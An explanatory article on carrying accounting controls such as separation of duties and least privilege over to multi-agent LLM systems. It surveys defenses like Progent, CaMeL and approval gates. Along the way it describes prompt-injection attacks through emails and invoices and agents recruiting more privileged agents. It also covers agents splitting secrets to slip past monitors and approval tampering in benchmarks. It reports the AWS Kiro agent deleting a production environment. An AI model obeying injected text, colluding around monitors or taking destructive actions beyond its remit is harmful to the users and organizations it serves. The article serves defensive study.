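# Applying organizational role design and separation of duties to multi-agent AI systems

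## What separation of duties, maker-checker rules and least privilege do in human organizations

Separation of duties, which accountants often call segregation of duties, splits a sensitive task among several people so that no one can complete it alone. Organizations usually combine it with the maker-checker rule, under which whoever creates a transaction may not approve it, and with least privilege, which gives each person only the access their current job needs. Banks, companies and governments have long used these controls to limit fraud and error by their own staff. Some now give parts of the same work to LLM agents, which are large language models that use tools to do things such as run commands, send messages or make payments. Whether the controls also work for agents depends on why they worked for people, and an ordinary payment to a supplier illustrates most of the reasons.

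### A supplier payment

Suppose a manufacturer receives an invoice for $4,800 from a firm that sells pump parts. A clerk registers the firm as a supplier, with its bank details, and enters the invoice. A manager checks the invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note, then approves it. A cashier sends the money to the registered bank account. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the ledger and the approved invoices, looking for payments without a match.

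Having one person enter invoices and another approve them stops the simplest theft. A clerk who could do both could register a shell company, enter its invoice for parts nobody ordered, approve it and collect the money. A manager who has to approve the invoice and asks for the delivery note will find that there is none. The same check catches honest mistakes, such as $48,000 typed for $4,800. Fraud examiners call this theft a billing scheme. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 investigated cases from 143 countries and territories, puts billing schemes at 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000.

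When the manager approves payments and the cashier makes them, the manager can't send money and the cashier can't decide what the company owes. A manager with both powers could approve a genuine invoice and send the payment to his own account. The accountant checks the cashier's payments against the approved invoices. If the cashier pays an invoice twice, or pays a cousin, the bank statement shows a transfer with no corresponding approved invoice. A cashier who also kept the books could hide that transfer with a false entry.

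The clerk in this arrangement both registers suppliers and enters invoices, so the manager's diligence is the only defense against invented suppliers. A larger firm would give the supplier register to someone else.

All of this supposes that the four employees act separately. If two of them conspire, the result depends heavily on which two.

| Who conspires | What they can try | Who can still catch it |
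|---|---|---|
| Clerk and manager | An approved invoice from an invented supplier | No colleague: the cashier pays in good faith and the accounts balance |
| Cashier and accountant | A payment to a private account, signed off as reconciled | No colleague, though the unpaid supplier will complain |
| Clerk and cashier | Payment of a false invoice that the manager never approved | The accountant, after the money has gone |
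| Manager and cashier | A payment with no invoice behind it | The accountant, after the money has gone |
| Clerk and accountant | A false invoice | The manager, before payment |
| Manager and accountant | Very little, since neither can enter an invoice or move money | The clerk and the cashier |

The accomplice may also be outside the company. A real supplier can send an inflated invoice and share the surplus with the manager who approves it, while everyone else does honest work.

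In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person, $125,000 for frauds by two people, and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. Nearly half of the cases (49%) involved more than one perpetrator. ACFE attributes the larger losses partly to groups being better able to get around controls. That is plausible, but the data cannot show whether it is true. The survey asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated, so it leaves out small frauds and undiscovered ones, and large thefts may require more people for reasons unrelated to controls. The data also exclude frauds that were deterred because a second person had to sign.

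### How accountants and computer scientists define the controls

Accounting separates duties by kind. The 2025 edition of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets for federal agencies, tells managers to separate authorizing transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets. In the supplier payment, the manager authorizes, the clerk records, the cashier handles the asset and the accountant reviews. The aim is to keep any one person from controlling all key aspects of a transaction. GAO acknowledges that separation lowers the risk of somebody overriding the controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees may collude. It also recognizes that some offices have too few people to split the work, and these must find some other control.

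GAO also distinguishes preventive controls, which act before the unwanted event, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. The manager's approval is preventive and the accountant's reconciliation is detective. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the cheaper way to deal with fraud and improper payments. The value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem it finds. An accountant who finds a false payment after three weeks may have nothing left to recover. In ACFE's study, 56% of the organizations recovered none of their losses.

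Computer scientists reached the same ideas by working on the problem of many users sharing one machine. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, which requires every program and user to have only the privileges the job needs. The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In the payment example, the cashier's login can release approved payments but cannot edit a supplier's bank details, so a thief who steals the cashier's password gains little.

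Their other principle, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credit the observation to Roger Needham and give as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people each give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. This protects against deception as well as theft, because someone who fools the clerk with a forged letter must also fool the manager.

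Saltzer and Schroeder also supplied the term "principal", which security papers still use. A principal is a human or an agent to which a system grants access and which is therefore accountable for its actions. The system records each principal's permissions and actions separately.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the two traditions together in 1987. They argued that computer security researchers had followed the military in focusing on secrecy, while businesses cared more about keeping their records correct. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the parts of their proposed policy: separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

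A well-formed transaction is a change to the data that a user can make only through an approved program, which keeps the records consistent. For example, a clerk cannot type over a balance in the ledger but can run the program "enter invoice", which writes both sides of the bookkeeping entry or neither. In Clark and Wilson's model, the system keeps a list of the programs each user may run and the data items each program may touch for that user, and it blocks everything else. Whoever certifies a program as correct may not run it.

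Such programs can keep the books consistent with one another, but they cannot check whether any pump parts arrived. Separation of duties provides an indirect check. As Nash and Poland explain Clark and Wilson's reasoning in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), a computer normally has no direct way to compare its records with the world, so the organization splits each operation into parts and has a different person carry out each one. If the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree, and came from people with no shared interest in lying, the delivery probably happened. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing at random who handles each operation, so that people planning a fraud could not count on being assigned to work together.

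*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes a separation policy as a requirement that no group of fewer than k users together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task. Paying a supplier takes the permissions to register, enter, approve and pay, which are split among three employees, so k can be as high as 3. But the fraud with the invented supplier takes only two dishonest people, because the cashier makes the payment without knowing about the fraud. The number of people whose permissions an action needs is therefore only an upper limit on the number who must be corrupt.

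### Static and dynamic separation

An organization that wants different people to enter and approve invoices can enforce this in two ways. Under static separation, a person may never hold both roles. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, call this strong exclusion and say its one advantage is simplicity, because an administrator only has to check that the two membership lists do not overlap. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles, but the system restricts their use.

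Static separation fits badly with the way offices work. Nash and Poland describe a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorize payment. When paper piles up, an idle officer helps with data entry, and when an invoice is complicated, a supervisor verifies it. But they write that the officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself, and the supervisor never authorizes payment on one she verified. A sensible rule therefore depends more on who has already handled the invoice than on job titles.

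Dynamic rules differ in what they prevent. The simplest version that Simon and Zurko describe bars anyone from being active in both roles at the same time. This is weak on its own, since an employee could create an order in the morning as a buyer and approve it in the afternoon as a manager. An object-based rule prevents this by barring users from acting on any item they have already acted on. It can be too strict, because some second actions are harmless. Simon and Zurko therefore propose a history-based rule, which lets a user take several steps on the same item but not all the steps of the task.

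Each of the stricter rules requires a record of who did what. Nash and Poland attach a label to every invoice, with one slot for each type of transaction. When an officer verifies the invoice, the system writes the officer's user ID into the "verify" slot. Before allowing any further step, it checks that the user has permission for that type of step, that the step is allowed on this invoice, and that the user's ID is not already in another slot. Nash and Poland had also seen lunchtimes when the only authorized person in the office had already handled the invoice. If the rules make everyone wait, staff borrow passwords, so they let a colleague with the right permission redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it.

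Botha and Eloff, in *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments* (2001), distinguish static from dynamic rules by when they are enforced. Administrators enforce static rules when they assign roles, while workflow software must enforce dynamic rules at each step of the process. Their standard example is a maker-checker rule: "A person may not approve his or her own purchase order." Their prototype checks the order's history and omits from each user's task list any task that would break the rule.

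Least privilege can follow the task a person is doing instead of their position. Suppose an accounts payable manager sometimes fills in as a buyer. While creating an order, the manager has a buyer's permissions and cannot approve anything, although a manager's rank would normally allow it. The system withdraws the buyer's permissions when the manager stops working on the task.

### Agents, weights and context

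A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a vast amount of writing, which sets the values of its weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds to input. The weights normally stay the same while the model is in use. One set of weights can serve many conversations at once, so two agents may well have shared weights, meaning they run on the same trained model and have the same knowledge and dispositions.

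A model gets the details of a particular job from its context, which is the instructions, conversation, documents and tool results available to it when it acts. It can use the details of a purchase order it has just read because the text is in its context. In a new conversation, those details are missing unless the surrounding software saved a note about the order and adds it to the new context.

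A developer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model writes a request, for example to look up a purchase order. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. What the agent can do depends on which requests the software will carry out and with whose credentials, so least privilege applies to those permissions.

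In a multi-agent system, several LLM agents with different roles communicate and work on a common task. The manufacturer could split the supplier payment among four agents. One would read the incoming mail and enter invoices, another would compare them with orders and delivery notes, a third would call the bank's payment service, and a fourth would reconcile the accounts. Each agent's role consists of its instructions, tools and access rights, and all four could run on the same model weights.

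Agents can be deceived in a way that has no exact human counterpart. Instructions from the company and documents from strangers both enter the model's context as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, a supplier could add an instruction to mark an invoice as verified, hidden in white text on a white page. If the agent reads that text and obeys it as an instruction, this is called prompt injection. A human clerk would not see the hidden text, and would probably report it if she did.

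### What the controls take for granted

The controls assume that the parties are distinct people. A computer system distinguishes only accounts, so one employee with two logins could create an order with one and approve it with the other. Simon and Zurko therefore insist that duties be split between users, not merely between principals such as accounts, and suggest that the system group each user's principals. Botha and Eloff also let an administrator declare two people to be in conflict. For example, if Tom and Dick are declared in conflict because they are brothers, the system treats them as a single user, and only their colleague Harry may approve an order that Tom created.

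These controls also assume that people err and yield to temptation independently. If a clerk gets one invoice in 50 wrong, and the manager overlooks one wrong invoice in ten whatever the mistake, then one invoice in 500 is wrong and gets past both. More get through if the manager tends to overlook the same mistakes that the clerk makes, and in the worst case the manager catches none of them. Similarly, a clerk who needs the manager's help to commit fraud must ask for it, and the manager may refuse and report him. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

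These controls also assume that the parties have something to lose, such as a job, a reputation or their liberty. According to ACFE, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and organizations referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement, with convictions in 72% of those referrals. Owners and executives escaped internal punishment more often than ordinary employees did (12% against 2%). Still, most people who consider a fraud have something at stake. In 88% of the cases, the perpetrator had no known earlier charge or conviction for fraud. How large a penalty has to be, and how collusion lasts or fails, are questions for economists.

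Finally, the controls assume that participants cannot create more participants. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, the RGL250, that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the payment, and the device produced an authentication code only after two officers had approved it, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team. The device recognized at most twelve officers, each with a password. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team to make collusion harder. The scheme works because each officer is one person, whom the bank hired and can identify. A Green officer who needs a Yellow approval cannot create another officer, so he has to persuade a colleague.

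## Least privilege: limiting what each agent can reach

A cashier's job changes slowly, so the company can list what the job needs, set up the login once and leave it unchanged for a year. An agent may get a different job with every request, described in a sentence or two of ordinary language.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a conventional program than to an agent. As Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an Android app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks permissions from a list, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed code to read, because the model works out the steps as it goes.

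In one example, a user asks a web browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could not reach the rest of GitLab or of the browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The permissions should change, but by now the agent's context may contain strangers' comments, any of which could include a planted instruction. Clearing the context before setting new permissions is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned.

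The right permissions can also depend on what the agent finds. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary covers both, so the agent should open a page the user never mentioned. But an attacker might also use a prompt injection to try to make the agent open such a page.

Companies usually give agents broader permissions than each task needs. In the deployments that *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes, administrators grant permissions by role, which changes slowly, while the work changes by the hour. For example, several coding agents may share one system for releasing software. Each is told which part is its own but can change all of it. According to the paper, nobody can fit permissions to single tasks in real systems. Two well-known designs attempt it anyway, at least for an agent that serves one user.

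### Progent: rules on every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a policy gate between the agent and its tools. A policy gate is ordinary software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action by fixed rules. Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, which are the details of a request, such as a message's recipient. If no rule allows a request, the gate refuses it and returns an error message, and the agent can then try something else.

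Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week." A language model writes the starting rules from the user's request alone, and they allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that it must summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. This requires reading emails, looking up the account and sending Slack messages, so the model proposes rules for all three. Once the agent has found the account name, the model tightens the Slack rule to allow messages only to that account.

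One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the agent obeys, the gate blocks the attempt because no rule allows sending email. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The injection could also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore checks every proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. The solver tests whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows and P′ is the proposed policy. If so, the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, and it takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

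Someone must still decide whether to approve each request for wider permissions. This is difficult because the genuine to-do list and the prompt injection both arrive by email, and following either would require wider permissions. An approver who always says yes will also grant the permissions an attacker needs.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten other scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports the corresponding task completion rates on AgentDojo. Completion fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without an attack but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack, presumably because injections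 no longer diverted the agent.

These headline results did not depend on careful approval, because the test approved every widening automatically. Most of the protection came from the starting rules. With no updates to them, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the starting rules and every widening, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates were widenings, so the reviewer had little to read, but a busy user may be less careful than a reviewer in an experiment.

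The researchers also used Progent to protect a team of a coordinator and six specialists, including a banking agent, a travel agent and a web agent. It stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected team. They applied one set of rules to the whole team because all the agents worked for the same user. Progent can also give each agent its own rules, which is closer to how a company would limit its clerk and its cashier, but the researchers didn't test that in this experiment.

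### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the mail

Progent lets the agent read anything and then checks what it tries to do. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a plan to message Bob about a meeting when his email address is somewhere in a chat channel.

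The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request but none of the chat. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the messages in the channel, extracts Bob's address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. To extract the address, the interpreter hands the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only fill in the requested value. A message in the channel saying "send all files to Eve" has no effect on the plan because the planner never receives it.

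The same message could still make the quarantined model return Eve's address as Bob's. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, and a policy function checks these labels before each tool call. A company could, for example, forbid messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. Here, the rule would also block messages to Bob's real address unless the company trusted the channel or somebody confirmed the address.

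The labels allow finer control than an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. A hijacked agent inside it can still send out confidential data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block that message because of where the data came from.

The software company ConductorOne uses a related split for agents that handle employees' system access requests. According to its paper *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection*, quarantined agents read the free text and usually reduce it to a choice from a fixed list. Privileged agents, which have a short list of tools, then approve or deny the request without seeing the original words. If an employee writes "this is critical, please approve," the privileged agent can learn that the request is urgent, but it doesn't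 receive the instruction to approve it. The company has not published attack tests.

CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, which is a problem when a rule concerns the whole job. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension translates the plan into a model of its possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. It can also enforce duties, which CaMeL has no natural way to express, such as a requirement to close or escalate every incident ticket.

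### What the reruns found

CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks. Two research groups that reran both designs in 2026 found a much higher cost.

| Design and who measured it | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | 1.0% | 76.3% |
| Progent, *SecureClaw* (2026) | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| Progent, *Kairos* (2026) | 5.4% | 82.1% |
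| CaMeL, *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| CaMeL, *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40.4% |

The exact percentages deserve some caution because SecureClaw and Kairos are competing defenses, and the reruns used different models and adapted code. The comparison between the designs is more consistent. In both reruns, CaMeL let almost no attacks through and completed about half as many tasks as Progent.

AgentDojo's tasks may also make these defenses look better than they are. The tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026) change more as the agent works on them. In that comparison, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the defenses than without one, although with most of them it had stayed above 50% on AgentDojo. A plan or set of rules fixed at the start is likely to work less well when the next step depends on what the agent has just read.

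Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions. For example, an invoice can list a thief's account number as the supplier's without containing any unusual instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), 23.1% of such attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode, on agents running GPT-5.2. CaMeL's strict mode was the only defense tested that stopped them all. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If a plan says "pay today if the email is marked urgent", the email determines whether the money moves, even though it supplies neither the amount nor the account.

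### Permissions that add up

Both designs were built mainly around a single agent's actions. A team of agents can do something that nobody authorized even if each agent has modest permissions. Suppose the manufacturer in the supplier payment example gives three agents access to a shared file of notes.

| Agent | Supplier bank details | Shared notes | Email outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Can read | Can write | No |
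| Reporting agent | No | Can read and write | No |
| Correspondence agent | No | Can read | Can send |
| The three together | Can read | Can read and write | Can send |

No agent can both read bank details and email an outsider. But an account number can still leave the company without any agent exceeding its permissions if the records agent copies it into the notes and the correspondence agent quotes the notes in a reply.

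Checking each message for secrets may not help, because agents can split a secret across several messages. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an access code, 1234, where one agent contributes 12, another contributes 34, and a third joins them. The researchers kept the proposed actions the same and varied only what the reviewing software could see. Of 480 forbidden actions, 413 went ahead when the software examined each piece separately, and none did when it examined the pieces together. In both cases, the agents completed 459 of the 480 permitted actions that their tasks required.

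The figure of 413 out of 480 doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers built the pieces so that each would pass inspection. When they let models write their own messages, the last agent reassembled a forbidden record in only 3 of 60 trials. That low rate may partly reflect poor performance overall, since the same teams delivered the record they were supposed to deliver in only 15 of 60.

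A gate can address the problem by keeping a record of earlier actions. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) attaches to each session a list of actions that must not occur together, such as reading a confidential file and sending an external email. After the agent reads the file, the gate blocks the email, even though the agent has permission for both actions. Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so that the result did not depend on any model's resistance to manipulation. The rate of data theft on AgentDojo fell to zero, from 75% to 100% depending on the type of task. Task completion also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. The guarantee covers only the combinations on the list.

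Some leaks escape even a gate that remembers the whole session. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday at ten and Thursday at two. The assistant offers the Tuesday time if the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and the Thursday time if it is a confidential job interview. Either reply is acceptable by itself, but the choice between them depends on the type of appointment, so it lets an outsider infer why the user is busy.

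Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot catch any leak of this kind if it sees only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. The rule requires two runs with the same free slots to produce the same offer. A single run cannot break that rule, so flagging one would be a false alarm. Nine language models approved almost every action when they judged actions one at a time, but they noticed the problem when they saw both runs. None of the six existing guardrails in the paper's survey compares runs.

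### The confused deputy

An agent with few permissions may be able to get around its limits by having an agent with more permissions act for it. Security researchers call the agent with more permissions a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler (a program that translates code) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, where it recorded how much computer time each customer used. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. UT Austin's lecture outline *The Confused Deputy* explains that a customer could name the billing file. The operating system would then let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there, and nothing checked whether the customer did.

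A company can reproduce this arrangement with AI agents by accepting the default settings. Now Assist, an AI product from the business software company ServiceNow, put agents in the same team by default and let them find one another. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni got a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones for a malicious task. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use this to copy sensitive data, change records and gain further privileges. Costello called it "expected behavior" under the default configuration, not a bug. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such agents, recommends supervising powerful agents and isolating them by duty.

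A manager who receives a request in an office usually knows who sent it and what that person may ask for. But an agent sees a message saying that someone approved a payment, and that message may be wrong or forged. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) therefore separates the ability to pass on a message, the right to authorize an action and the ability to carry it out. In its reimbursement example, one agent may forward a claim that a payment was approved, but may not approve or trigger the payment. The payment tool itself checks for proof of approval.

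Muruaga's design also reduces authority at each handover. When one agent asks another for help, the helper may perform only the actions that both the requester's permissions and its own role allow, and it must obey both parties' prohibitions. Suppose the mail agent may only read invoices, while the banking agent may read invoices and send payments. When the mail agent asks for help, the banking agent can only read invoices for it. A legitimate payment must therefore start with someone who has the authority to pay. Under this rule, Tymshare's compiler could not have written to the billing file on a customer's instructions.

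### Amazon's Kiro agent

In December 2025, Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), disrupted an AWS system using permissions it had been given. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it.

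The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a published reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. That region was in mainland China, according to an AWS statement obtained by Reuters and carried by The Standard. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions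 than expected" and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

The two accounts differ more about blame than about permissions. In both, someone was using a role with more access than the job required. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same damage through that role. But if the Financial Times has the facts right, the agent also made a poor choice that the role allowed it to carry out. Kiro's default request for authorization would not have added an independent check, because it goes to the engineer already using the tool.

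Afterwards, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should not generally be able to run commands on live systems.

Soon afterwards, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for about six hours, Fortune (2026) reported. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a longer trend of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). In a later article, Fortune (2026) reported Amazon's public position that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

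### How much still depends on the agent

A well-placed limit works on a dishonest agent as well as on an honest one. If the banking tool refuses every payment above $5,000, it blocks a $48,000 payment whether the agent misread the invoice, obeyed an injection or meant to steal. Muruaga's test comes closest to showing this, because it assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent's next action. Progent and CaMeL assume a narrower threat, in which the user's request is honest and the attacker works through outside data, so their low attack success rates are not evidence about a model that pursues a goal of its own.

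Much still depends on how an agent uses the permissions it has. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring the attacker's product. In Muruaga's results, checking whether an action fitted the declared task reduced the success rate of attempts to manipulate data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that looked relevant to the task.

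Weak limits can also go unnoticed when an agent behaves well. Pandey and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation they tried, but they credited the model, since no monitor had caught anything. A different agent, running on an open-weight model, went beyond what its user had consented to in 22 of 60 runs, even though each step passed its own check. A company that replaced the first model with the second and kept the same permissions would make its system much less safe.

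Competence matters as well, because whoever sets the limits has to know what the job needs. In Progent, a language model writes the rules. Results varied by model, but fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with any model tested. At AWS, people had made the role too broad. Even a correct role for repairing a live system may have to include the power to delete part of it, and least privilege then cannot stop an agent from deleting the wrong part. Someone else has to review the deletion before it happens.

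## Separating proposal, approval and execution

A second party can stop a bad deletion only if the system lets it step in after the agent decides and before the computer acts. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built and tested such a system, with four roles between an agent and the operating system. The system is named after the Three Departments of Chinese government history, of which one drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out.

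### One deletion, four roles

Suppose the manufacturer's agent is about to delete last year's temporary invoice files. The planner drafts a short script that deletes the contents of one folder. It can submit this action as an ordinary command or as a structured intent, a form with fixed fields for the operation, the full file paths and the other details. The form is easier to check because the gate does not have to work out what a line of code would do.

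The policy gate compares the request with a file of 17 rules. It can allow the deletion, deny it or refer the request to a person. If the person does not answer in time, the request counts as denied. The executor checks the approval again and then runs the script. Each step adds an entry to a log. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

These are roughly the jobs of the clerk, manager, cashier and accountant in the supplier payment. But ordinary software now does the manager's and cashier's jobs, so the decision on a given request does not depend on which model proposed it.

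Jing assumes that the agent itself is the attacker, perhaps because of a prompt injection. The agent can write any request it likes, change a file after approval, and try to forge or reuse approvals. It cannot alter the gate, the rules or the log, because it has no write access to them. Jing's attacker is therefore more powerful than the one Progent and CaMeL assume.

### One approval for one action

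The agent could replace the deletion script after the gate approved it. Jing's first version allowed this because it checked that the request was the approved one but did not check the script file. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven such attempts deleted the decoy.

The gate now computes a hash of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Both the gate and the executor recompute the hash before the script runs. After this fix, none of the seven attempts worked. In the benchmark's 31 cases where the agent changed an approved action or misused an approval, adding the executor's check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

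An early version also let an agent use the same approval twice. The fault wasn't visible in the log, because each entry looked like an ordinary approved action. Jing discovered it only by replaying a used approval in a test. The system had blocked 77.8% of replays, and it blocked all of them once approvals became single-use. The executor records each use itself, so that a failure in a later step cannot leave the approval valid.

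Design review had missed both faults, as well as two others that testing exposed. One of these was a programming error that made some requests fail every time. Because the system treated those failures as refusals, the error made the system look stricter. The other fault affected the log.

Single-use approvals don't always stop an agent from repeating an action, because agents retry. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again and receives a new single-use approval for the same transfer. Although it uses each approval only once, it sends a second $500 that the user did not agree to.

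Xu and colleagues' remedy is a lasting record of the user's decision, separate from any approval code issued for it. The record should guarantee that:

transfers made ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ transfers the user confirmed

The software that keeps the record can enforce the last two inequalities on its own. Enforcing the first also depends on the bank. Every retry carries the same reference number, and the bank must recognize it and return the earlier result instead of paying again.

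*L3M* (2026), a system for running teams of agents, uses a similar split for software builds. A writer edits a build script but cannot run it, a gate approves the script's exact bytes by hash, and an executor runs only those bytes. Any edit withdraws the approval, but an unchanged script can run any number of times. That suits a build, which can usually run twice without harm, but not a payment.

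Even an exact approval is of little use if the approver misunderstood the action. European payment rules address this by requiring that the payer see the amount and the payee, and by tying the authentication code to both, so that changing either cancels the code. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same idea to agents. A gateway that the agent cannot reach writes the approval notice from the actual request, and later executes its stored copy of that request.

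Kodathala and colleagues tested the gateway's notice on 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description of the action, and 98% when they read the notice. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the notice, and none with the description. Most of those refusals were reactions to placeholder text in the test materials, and without them the rate would have been 2%. The researchers also examined existing software for running agents. In four of the eight products they could measure, an action could be changed after it was approved and before it ran.

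### What the roles stopped and what the sandbox stopped

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules, the 31 cases of tampering with approvals, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing ran them on eight versions of the system. The main measure is how many of the 122 attempts succeeded, excluding five that could not have run on any system.

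| Version | Attacks that succeeded, of 117 | Legitimate tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full role structure | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full role structure with the executor's file check | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Most of the improvement came from the simple gate, which separates proposing an action from approving it. The gate stopped 64 attacks, the rest of the role structure stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more. The 15 can't be attributed to a particular role because Jing added several features at once, including logging and a rule to refuse when something breaks. The executor's file check made no difference to this measure because it protects against tampering after approval.

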